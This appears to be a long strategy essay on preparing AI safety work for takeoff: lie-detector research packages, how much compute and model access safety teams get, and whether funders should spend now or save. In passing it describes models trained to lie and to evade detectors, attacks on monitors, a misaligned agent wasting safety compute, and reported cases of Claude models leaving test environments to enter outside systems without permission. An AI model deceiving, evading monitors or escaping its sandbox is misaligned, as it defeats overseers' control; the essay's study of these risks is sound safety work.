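People can write research plans now for the agents to try later. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on many different test models, reading several layers of a model's internal activity together, and training models to confess when asked whether they lied. They also want tests in which one team trains models to evade the detectors and another tries to catch those models. Nobody had tested their detectors this way, so it would be a good first project for AI researchers.

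The package also needs people who can judge the results. The detector that scored highest on trained lies (0.82) was an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning. An agent told to maximise balanced accuracy would probably recommend it. But Cooney and colleagues selected their examples by checking that the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning, so the test favoured a judge that reads it. Someone who had built such test models would spot this quickly, but a reviewer who saw only the scores might miss it.

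The next table shows how the package could save time when a new model arrives. All the figures are invented, in working days.

| Part | Starting from nothing | With the package | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Data | 10 | 1 | Check which answers the new model knows |
| Test models | 20 | 5 | Train flawed versions of the new model and verify their beliefs |
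| Measure | 5 | 1 | Reset the threshold for flagging an answer |
| Research plans | 5 | 1 | Drop plans that no longer apply |
| Experiments | 5 | 5 | Run them |
| Judging results | 10 | 4 | Look for errors that the team has not met before |
| Total | 60 | 17 | |

In a four-month window, the prepared team would have its answer with about 14 weeks left, while the other team would have about five weeks left. AI would reduce some of these time savings, since it can already write most of the data. The most valuable parts to finish early are probably the ones that are harder to speed up: agreeing on what counts as a lie, verifying hidden beliefs and learning how such experiments go wrong.

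Even the prepared team would miss some deadlines. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a new model, which gives ten working days. A team with the package could finish testing in that time only if it had practised enough to cut another seven working days from the testing.

### Spending months to save days

Some safety researchers think today's experiments are poor substitutes for experiments on dangerous AI but still worth running as practice. They expect most of the important work to happen after a company trains its first really dangerous model and before it starts using that model internally. The company might employ far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has now, and each day of delay could cost it a billion dollars in revenue. Safety researchers' time would then be so scarce that months of practice now could be worthwhile even if they saved only days later.

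Practice now could save time later. A team would know which technique to try first, even if the exact numbers from earlier experiments no longer applied. It could reuse its software. It would also know before an emergency who is good at particular tasks, such as attacking a monitor or interpreting a model's internal activity.

If a team spends 60 days practising now to save two days in an emergency, the practice is worthwhile only if a day in the emergency is worth more than 30 days now. That is plausible when a company is about to start using a dangerous model. It is less plausible if companies gradually swap new components into a large system until it becomes dangerous without anyone noticing, because there might then be no single period to save days for.

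A more serious objection is that practice can teach the wrong lesson. A team that has run a misleading experiment may go into the emergency with more confidence and less understanding than a team that has run none. People who favour rehearsal reply that researchers should take only rough conclusions from it, but admit that newcomers often read too much into the results. Even rough conclusions can be wrong, as happened with lie detection. Experiments with instructed lies suggested that the detectors worked quite well, but most then did little better than chance on trained lies. Rehearsals are most useful when somebody is trying to make them fail. In this case, researchers discovered the problem in June 2026 by running a harder rehearsal, rather than after a company had relied on one of the detectors.

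### Building useful AI tools earlier

People can also speed up the development of AI tools that would help throughout takeoff. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends accelerating tools that help people foresee problems, such as forecasting systems; tools that help them cooperate, such as systems for negotiating or verifying treaties; and tools for particular dangers, including automated alignment research. The market will probably produce many of these eventually, but having a protective tool a few months sooner could matter a great deal if it then arrives before the danger it addresses.

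Forethought suggests collecting specialised data, including the working notes and conversations that researchers normally throw away, and building ways to grade an AI system's performance. People could also write better supporting software for existing models and remove practical obstacles to adoption, such as awkward interfaces or a lack of trust. A safety organisation could start with its own work, where frequent tasks with clear inputs and outputs are the easiest to hand over to AI. Standard templates and examples of good work make these tasks even easier to hand over.

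In *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (2026), Forethought applies the same approach to research on broad strategy, such as identifying new risks from technology. It thinks preparation could make AI useful for this research three to six months earlier. Besides data and benchmarks, it proposes better infrastructure than journals and peer review for AI researchers to build on one another's results. It also proposes training human managers to get the most out of the latest AI systems.

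In March 2025, Forethought suggested that about 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophe should already be focusing on AI tools. One sympathetic reader suggested about 5%, partly because businesses and governments also want good forecasts and negotiating tools and will pay for them. The reader thought the field's main contribution would be data and feedback for AI that does safety research, and that gathering the data would be quick because most organisations keep their old drafts. But old drafts don't necessarily record why researchers dropped one idea and kept another. Researchers can easily write down their reasons at the time, but may not remember them two years later.

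### When the groundwork goes to waste

New kinds of AI may make today's preparation useless, as deep learning did to earlier translation software. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) therefore favours good datasets over software that compensates for one model's weaknesses. Hobbhahn expects AI as capable as the best safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He still thinks it is worth doing, because even a few months' head start would let people use each AI system to make the next one safer.

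If new models stopped reasoning in readable text, the lie-detector package's AI judge and its main check on hidden beliefs would both fail. The definition of a lie would still apply, and the translation test would still work because it depends only on what the model does.

People may also prepare for the wrong things because they misjudge what AI will be able to do. One interpretability researcher worried that now was the wrong time for their experiments, since AI could probably do many of them later and people might not need them to use early AI systems safely. But the researcher didn't trust their forecasts of which research AI would automate first, and had found it hard to develop new concepts without running experiments. They concluded that people should shift somewhat towards work that will be hard for AI, but keep a mix of projects not extremely different from the one they would choose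 if they ignored automation. Good tests and clear definitions are fairly safe things to prepare, because human researchers can use them too if AI help comes late.

Better tools for safety could also speed up capabilities research. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for tools such as automated negotiation, which have little to do with how companies build AI. It is more concerned about automated research, where progress in one field can spill over into another. For those tools, people have to weigh the benefit of having them sooner against the other preparations they could have made if AI had arrived later.

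The lie-detector package suggests which kinds of preparation might mainly help safety. A collection of lies and deliberately dishonest models is of little use to anyone trying to make AI more capable, but a system that lets hundreds of agents propose, run and score experiments could serve capabilities research just as well if someone swapped out the safety benchmark. People who want to help safety more than capabilities should therefore share the tests and test models freely, and be more careful about publishing improvements to the agents that use them.

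## Will safety work get compute and access to the best models during takeoff?

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have publicly promised safety research a fixed share of its AI labour or compute during takeoff. The best-known promise of compute for safety, made by OpenAI in 2023, did not last a year. Outsiders can now inspect more of what happens inside the companies, but few can use the strongest models for their own research.

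### What safety research competes with

AI research labour runs on chips, and a chip running a safety team's agents can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve paying customers. The agents' experiments need compute too. An agent might take minutes to think of a new way to train deception out of a model, but testing the idea requires training the model.

More AI labour increases competition for compute. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He thinks AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration because this extra compute matters so much. Pistillo and colleagues cite leading AI researchers who think a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of its current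 compute would probably progress more slowly than it does today. Safety research usually needs less compute than capabilities research, but a large enough supply of AI safety researchers would also be limited by compute.

Extra compute for safety can come from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in an economic model. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capabilities research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But people also spend longer living with each dangerous level of AI and wait longer for better products.

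In Gan's main example, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. Moving some of the compute that serves customers to safety work, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting danger is lower. The best policy he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These probabilities depend on assumptions about how fast safety research reduces danger, so they are not forecasts. The model suggests that a company could do a lot for safety without falling behind its rivals on capabilities, although it would lose some revenue.

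### What 1%, 5% and 20% would buy

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it would spend about $13.3 billion in four months. In August, it had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

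The table shows what a safety team would get from different shares of these totals. The fourth column uses the $18,000 cost of Anthropic's April project on weak supervisors. The last column uses an invented cost of $50 million for an experiment on a model close to the size of the company's best. Each of these two columns assumes the team spends all its money on that kind of work.

| Safety's share | Compute over four months | Share of the 30,000 agents | Small projects it could buy | Large experiments it could buy |
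|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $133 million | 300 | 7,400 | 2 |
| 5% | $667 million | 1,500 | 37,000 | 13 |
| 20% | $2.7 billion | 6,000 | 148,000 | 53 |

Even 1% of compute would be enough for more small projects than people could read about, but for very few large experiments. Large experiments matter because results from small models do not always carry over to larger ones, as Anthropic found in April. A team with 1% could run only two and would have to choose them very well, whereas a team with 20% could run enough to make many wrong choices.

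Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Safety's share of the company's total compute is smaller, because customers use some of the rest. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of one company's compute in which research and development takes 68% of the total. If Anthropic's division were similar, safety research would get about 4% of its total compute, or roughly $530 million over four months.

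### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to this.

The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but managers routinely turned them down. The team published research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share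 at 1–2%.

Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore have given the team very little for years without clearly breaking its promise.

The promise was also weaker than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was about tripling each year. If the company's total compute had grown at that rate while the team received a fifth of the July 2023 amount every year, the team's share would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. The fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027, may be when safety researchers need compute most.

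Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, one of its two leaders, voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. But one source said the compute shortage had existed from the start.

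Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024. Jan Leike, the other leader, resigned days later and wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Fortune (2024) reported that many more safety researchers had left by August, including several who had worked on Superalignment. OpenAI later said it was still upholding its commitment, which it now described as covering safety work across the whole company. Critics replied that everyone had understood the 2023 announcement to mean compute for the team.

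### What companies promise now

In October 2025 Ajeya Cotra and her interviewer, Wiblin, discussed the companies' plan to redirect AI labour towards safety during the window. Wiblin noted that no company had said what fraction it would redirect, and that still appears to be true.

The four layers of the White House accord of 29 September 2026 include no minimum amount of compute or AI labour for safety work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists what companies should have: controls that monitor their models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. A company could meet all four while spending 1% of its compute on safety research, provided that this was enough to run the controls.

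Anthropic has been more open than most, but it has not said that its safety share will rise to any particular level, or that it won't fall. In September, Amodei wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. The 6% was measured over one week in July, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree to slow down together. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the 6%. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR's autumn assessment was supposed to check Anthropic's safety compute, but that this check was dropped partway through.

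A company could promise its safety team 20% of its chips but let the team use only last year's model. If the newest model did research five times as well, the team would have much less than a fifth of the company's useful AI labour. A good promise would therefore cover which models the team can use, as well as how many chips.

Someone also has to decide how the safety team spends its share of compute. Pistillo and colleagues warn that if AI agents take over these decisions, a misaligned agent could approve safety experiments that use up compute but yield no new knowledge.

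### Access for people outside the companies

Several groups now see frontier models or company data before the public does, mainly to look for dangers. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials test new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation coordinates the tests, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and other threats to national security.

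The terms of this kind of access can be hard to learn. A 2 June presidential order led to a voluntary framework that gives the government priority access to frontier models, but the administration kept the framework confidential. A coalition of advocacy groups objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Unless the terms become public, safety researchers can't tell whether officials may use the models for research or only test them, or whether anyone else could get similar access.

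METR has probably had the deepest access of any independent organisation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether agents inside the companies might start running without permission. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's later work at the company, telling METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether the missing evidence mattered to its conclusions.

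Anthropic has also given outside evaluators some permanent access, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. It plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them see roughly what its own risk assessors see. Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun, and he wants the law to require embedded evaluators at other companies.

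An evaluator who can inspect a company's best model can't necessarily use a thousand copies of it for alignment research. Most independent researchers have to buy access to whatever models the companies sell. During takeoff, companies may keep their best models for internal use and charge much more for the others because chips have become so valuable. Running 100 projects like Anthropic's April one would cost a research group about $1.8 million at that project's prices. If prices rose tenfold, the same money would pay for only ten projects.

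Companies could give safety researchers discounts or a reserved amount of free use, though this would still cost someone money, because customers might have paid for that use. Companies could also give outside safety researchers early access. For example, Anthropic could let them use each new frontier model during its promised 14-day wait. This would give them at least a brief lead over capabilities research, although two weeks is short for a group new to the model.

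Early access also carries risks, because more users means more chances for someone to steal a model or learn how the company built it. A company could reduce this danger by letting outsiders submit experiments for its own staff to run, so that the model never left its computers. That would work for experiments with a clear design, but less well for exploratory research, where each result changes what the researcher wants to try next. The company could also delay outside experiments whenever compute ran short.

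### Ways to secure a share in advance

A public commitment is the easiest kind to get, but OpenAI's shows how easily one can fail. Competition makes failure more likely, because a company that keeps its promise while its rivals don't may fall behind. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against letting the industry police itself when a handful of companies are racing for customers and investment. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race while preparing to go public. Shareholders who bought in expecting rapid growth might object if the company took a fifth of its compute away from paying customers.

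A commitment can still be useful if it is precise enough for outsiders to notice when a company breaks it. It would need to state what total safety's share of compute is calculated from, the dates, what counts as safety research, and who checks. Gan's model is a reason to commit early. Among the fixed shares he tested, committing before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities.

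Contracts and similar agreements make the promise enforceable. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from it. The most important, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A similar agreement in the future could include a minimum share of compute for safety work.

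The current one sets a duty but no number, and directors could sincerely decide that the mission requires OpenAI to beat a less careful rival. A company might not keep to a number either. If a day's delay costs it a billion dollars in revenue, as some safety researchers expect, a $100 million penalty won't stop it from taking chips back from safety work. A lawsuit could easily last longer than a four-month window.

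A law could apply to every company at once, so none would fall behind the others by obeying it. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the disclosures, and that capabilities research get no more than 15% of each company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to establish more lasting rules.

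A cap on capabilities research would not by itself give much compute to safety research. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Research on things other than capabilities nearly triples, but only from 4% to 11%. A legal minimum for safety research would make the increase more certain, since companies would otherwise choose how to use the freed compute.

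Enforcement would be difficult under either kind of rule. Under the full version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026), companies would log every job with details such as its chips, user, model and data. Dean and Larsen accept that basic logging would be too unreliable if companies tried hard to get around a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, an auditor could tell a safety share of 20% from one of 5%, but not 5% from 1%.

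A company could also relabel some of its other work as safety. Training agents to follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and easier to sell, and a company under pressure would probably count all of it as safety work. Rivals abroad might not face the same law, and there is little sign that the United States is close to passing one. The White House accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

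Governments and charities could avoid some of these problems by owning chips, which AI companies couldn't take back. Compute is still available outside the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It expects their share to grow, which could make compute harder to buy or rent.

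The more serious weakness is that chips are not much use without a good model to run on them. An owner that can't get the best models would have to run openly available ones, which are enough for much of today's safety research but might not be able to do the work that matters most during takeoff. The owner would also need a contract to run a company's newest models, and the company might refuse to renew it once those models became valuable enough. A fixed stock of chips also shrinks relative to the companies' growing stocks. If a charity bought 1% as much compute as Anthropic has, and Anthropic's compute kept growing fourfold each year, the charity would have only 0.25% as much after one year. A government could keep up more easily, but in a crisis it might want its chips for military work.

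### The bargaining power of safety staff

Safety staff inside a company don't need a law or a contract to argue for compute, and they can see when managers stop providing it. But they can succeed only if other people listen. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a written promise of compute and was co-led by one of the company's co-founders, but it lost most of its influence when he lost his.

The staff's main source of bargaining power is the threat to leave, which weakens as AI becomes able to do their work. Suppose a safety team has 25 people and AI can do 40% of their work. The other 60% needs only 15 people, so ten could resign without reducing the team's output. Anyone who wants to use this bargaining power to obtain a share of compute may have only about a year to do it.

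The example leaves out the quality of the work. The people who resign might be the only ones able to tell when an AI system's safety research is wrong, and they become more valuable as AI produces more research to judge. However, a company in a race might not realize this until it has relied on a bad result.

A different reply is that safety staff never had much power of their own. On this view, companies fund safety research mainly because their best capabilities researchers care about it, and those researchers are very hard to replace. Automating safety research would then make little difference until AI could replace the capabilities researchers too. Amodei's account of hiring gives this some support. He writes that many candidates joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those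 companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this. The mechanism is still plausible while companies compete for people, but it will matter less when they compete mainly for chips.

Staff have also struggled to turn shared concern into results. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI got the contract. That dispute was about a moral limit anyone could understand, and it would be much harder to get hundreds of people at rival companies to sign a letter about how much compute goes to interpretability.

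The strongest reason to expect companies to give safety work some compute is that they need the work themselves. They can't sell agents that ignore instructions or break into other people's computers, and they can't safely use such agents for their own research. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Each incident gives the company a commercial reason to spend more on monitoring and alignment, even if its safety staff have no power.

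This self-interest probably protects some kinds of safety work much better than others. A company benefits immediately from a monitor that stops its agents from hacking a customer, but not from an experiment on whether the model after next might scheme. If the experiment finds a problem, the company may have to delay a product. In a race, managers could fully fund the monitor and keep postponing the experiment while truthfully saying that they were spending more on safety than ever. Safety staff who still have bargaining power would therefore do best to ask for a written minimum of resources for research with no immediate product use, including time on the company's newest model.

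## Should funders spend now or save money to buy AI research later?

Funders should probably spend most of the money they can use well now, and keep a smaller reserve for buying AI labour. Saved money may buy much more research once AI improves, but it will be worth little if the time for useful research runs out first or if companies stop selling access to their best AI systems. The two best-known models of this question date from before AI could do much research, so neither is enough to determine how large the reserve should be.

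### Nobody can go back and fund an early arrival

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world where it arrives in the five decades after that. Most people thought the later arrival was far more likely. But only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have a chance to prepare for a late one. The field will also have done less work before an early arrival, so each extra unit of work counts for more.

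His formula for the value of work on an early arrival (S), relative to work on a late one (L), is:

v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of each arrival, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work people will have done by each arrival. Today's work is usually more relevant to dangers that are close. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of success grows with the logarithm of total work, so an extra unit of work is worth less when r is large.

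His colleagues' median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. So work on an early arrival looked about three times as valuable, even though they thought a late arrival was more than four times as likely. But their estimates of the last ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and using 1.4 lowers the product to 0.46.

In a second version of the model, work done today attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total work so far lasts as the field grows. This version gave 0.66, which slightly favours preparing for a late arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two versions and concluded only weakly that early arrivals deserved more attention.

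The case is stronger in December 2026. His "soon" period ends in 2035, and many forecasters expect AI to automate AI research well before then. If a funder now thinks the two periods are equally likely and keeps the other medians, the two versions give 15 and 3.

The same reasoning applies to saving. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the window closes in two years, when the field will have spent $2 billion in total, and an 80% chance that it closes in ten years, when the field will have spent $20 billion. An extra million dollars spent now on research that helps in both cases is worth 0.2/2 + 0.8/20 = 0.14, in arbitrary units. A million saved for five years helps only in the second case, so it is worth 0.8/20 = 0.04. Saving is better only if the money buys more than 3.5 times as much research in five years. Investments would have to grow by about 28% a year to achieve that on their own,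 but cheaper AI labour might make it possible.

### How fast should a funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) presents a more detailed model, built for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings that earn a return.

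Both research and influence have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's growth in research. Influence also loses half its value in about three years. The chance that AI goes well depends on both and follows an S-shaped curve, so extra spending helps little at low levels, a lot at middle levels, and little again at high levels. The user enters about 40 inputs, including when AGI (human-level AI) might arrive and how hard safety is. The software searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success.

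The table gives the average share of its money the funder should spend each year until 2030. The figure in brackets is how much better the best schedule does than spending a constant 4% a year.

| Difficulty of safety | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38% better) | 18% (18% better) | 15% (12% better) |
| Medium | 30% (39% better) | 12% (15% better) | 10% (12% better) |
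| Hard | 35% (12% better) | 8% (6% better) | 5% (2% better) |

In 2022 the field was spending at most 3% of its capital a year, so spending more was better in every case. The gains are smaller, typically 5–15%, compared with a funder who spends each year's investment returns. Cook later ran the model with random values for nearly all the inputs, and the best fixed rate fell to 4–6% a year. The finding that funders were spending too little therefore looks more reliable than the figure of 35%, which depends on AGI coming early.

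Most forecasts made in late 2026 fall at or before the early end of the table. The AI Futures Project's contributors expect AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027, while Ord's median for transformative AI was 2038 as of March. These are different milestones, but a funder who agrees with the AI Futures Project has even less time than in the table's 2030 column.

The main results leave out AI labour, which is now the best reason to save. The model has an optional "fire alarm", a warning that lets the funder spend some of its remaining money shortly before AGI arrives. But Cook assumed this money would buy very little research, because only a few people inside AI companies could do useful work by then. Doubling the money would add only about 3.5% to the research done in that period. Someone who expects to hire thousands of AI researchers at that point would need a much higher figure.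 Cook and Corlouer say users can enter one, or set the cost of research to fall over time.

Even with these low returns, a six-month alarm during which the funder spent 10% of its money improved the result by 36%. Surprisingly, the alarm also raised the optimal spending rate beforehand. One likely reason is that earlier research makes last-minute research more productive in the model. This resembles the multiplicative model of AI-assisted research and suggests that a funder who plans to buy AI labour later should also pay for more human research now.

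Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is its poor treatment of research funded by others. They also assume that spending can't delay AGI and that returns diminish at the same rate throughout. Many inputs are quick guesses, some made with no more than five minutes' thought.

### Paying for AI instead of salaries

In her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra said that more than 80% of the grant money at Open Philanthropy, where she was then a senior adviser, went to salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might need to go to AI companies for use of their models, or to renting chips. She suggested that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, track its AI spending separately and check whether that share was rising as fast as AI was improving. It could also shift its grants towards subjects that AI was good at, such as mathematics.

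Cotra imagined asking whether the foundation would be ready if the window opened in six years. According to Cognitive Revolution, she had written by March 2026 that she had underestimated AI again, because some of her January predictions were already coming true. A savings plan based on a forecast can also become outdated within months.

Cotra's interviewer, Wiblin, worried that donors would hesitate for too long because they feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra agreed, and added that large grants had to pass through as many as four layers of staff. AI might also become excellent at safety research while still making bad mistakes in grantmaking, so the foundation's staff might not notice from their own work that it was time to spend.

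In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn argues that funders should aim to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on AI safety over the next two or three years, and that ordinary grants can't grow fast enough. To begin sooner, he proposes grants that increase in steps, with conditions that the funder and the research team agree on in advance.

| Grant | For AI use and compute | For staff and other costs | What the team must show first |
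|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | A promising plan, ideally with some evidence |
| $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | That spending more improves an agreed measure of safety |
| $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | That the trend continues with little loss of returns |

The share for staff and other costs falls from 40% to 7%. If the trend holds, the team might move from the second grant to the third within a few months. The team must publish enough for others to repeat the work. If it can improve its score only by gaming the measure, the funder should probably end the project.

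Hobbhahn thinks monitoring is one of the best uses for such a grant. AI systems could produce millions of examples of agents misbehaving, then take turns attacking a monitor and improving it. They could also search for situations where a model behaves badly, and make those situations more realistic than today's tests. He would fund conceptual alignment research too, but expects many of those projects to fail early. Progress there might help capabilities research, so he wants researchers funded for that work to be more careful about what they publish.

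The $100 million is slightly less than Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a day, so even the largest grant would pay for thousands of small experiments but few large ones.

### Can funders spend the money well?

One critic objected to Hobbhahn's example of a safety measure, which counts the seriously misaligned "features" (patterns in a model's internal activity) that a team finds. Even a well-aligned model has to recognise terrible behaviour, so it will probably have features that represent it, and a team might find thousands of them without making any model safer. The critic also argued that $100 million is a noticeable fraction of all the money available for the problem, so a good score should mean that the team has solved a noticeable fraction of the problem.

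Another critic asked what an outside team could do that a team inside Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't, since the companies have better models and more compute. Outsiders can at least publish results that a company would rather keep private, but that advantage matters less if the research needs the newest models.

Funders may run out of people to choose and oversee grants before they run out of money. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that grantmaking has to be so hard, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The commenter also said that SFF, another funder, hires people for a month or two to investigate organisations and then gives away millions. But the five organisations would take only $50 million in total, less than half of Hobbhahn's largest grant, so these examples don't show that anyone could quickly grant billions.

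A funder could save its staff's time by offering prizes for results. The Ansari X Prize, launched in 1996, offered $10 million for a private crewed spacecraft and drew about $100 million in investment. Aligning an AI system would be harder to judge than a spaceflight, because a prize for it would need the same trustworthy measure of safety that the large grants lack.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. It reports that the foundation's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The foundation still describes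 staff time as the main limit on what it can achieve.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money will pay for researchers, AI use and chips, but not for large training runs. $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the team needs. Hobbhahn's scheme is stricter, because teams would have to show that more spending improves safety before they got most of the money. But it requires a good measure of safety at the start, and Resolution's researchers may first have to work out what to measure.

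Other funders also pay partly in compute:

- Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing to British safety researchers over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). If the company spreads it evenly, $150 million will arrive after the first two years, which may be too late.
- The Alignment Project, run by UK AISI, has £27 million for alignment research, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications.
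- Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits per project for research on open-weight models.

Much more money may be coming. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies going public. Anthropic has since done so. A tenth of that sum would be about four times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. New donors without staff could let others decide for them, as Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

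### A worked example

Suppose a funder can buy research today or wait a year. All the figures are illustrative. In a year, AI makes research four times cheaper, and there is a 50% chance that the funder can still get access to good enough models. An extra unit of research is then worth only 40% of what it is worth now, because less time remains to use it and other people have done more research in the meantime. Compared with spending now, waiting returns:

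4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

The funder loses a fifth of the value by waiting. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

| Change | Return from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | Spend now |
| Research becomes six times cheaper | 1.2 | Wait |
| The chance of access is 80% | 1.28 | Wait |
| An extra unit keeps 60% of its value | 1.2 | Wait |
| Savings grow by 30% during the year | 1.04 | Wait, barely |
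| Without access, the money still buys research at today's price | 1.0 | Neither |
| An extra unit keeps only 25% of its value | 0.5 | Spend now |

Waiting does as well as spending now if research becomes five times cheaper, if the chance of access is 62.5%, or if an extra unit of research keeps half its value. None of these is far from the starting assumptions, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to wait.

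A fourfold fall in the cost of research is plausible. In the TasteVal experiments, the best models' efficiency at choosing experiments had been doubling about every three months, which would make them sixteen times as efficient after a year if the trend continued. But efficiency here means how much computing time a model needs, and the price of computing could rise.

When research gets cheaper for everyone, each extra unit also becomes less valuable, because other funders buy more too. If the price falls to a quarter and everyone spends the same amount of money as before, they get four times as much research. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, each extra unit is then worth a quarter as much, and the saver's advantage disappears even before counting the risk of losing access. Saving for cheap AI labour therefore works best for problems that other people will neglect.

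A large funder can also split its money between the two options. Suppose the value of its spending at each date grows with the square root of the amount, and a given amount does 80% as much good if spent later. The funder would do best to spend about 61% now and save 39%, because the first grants at either date do more good than the last. A small donor has little effect on these returns and can choose whichever option the field is neglecting.

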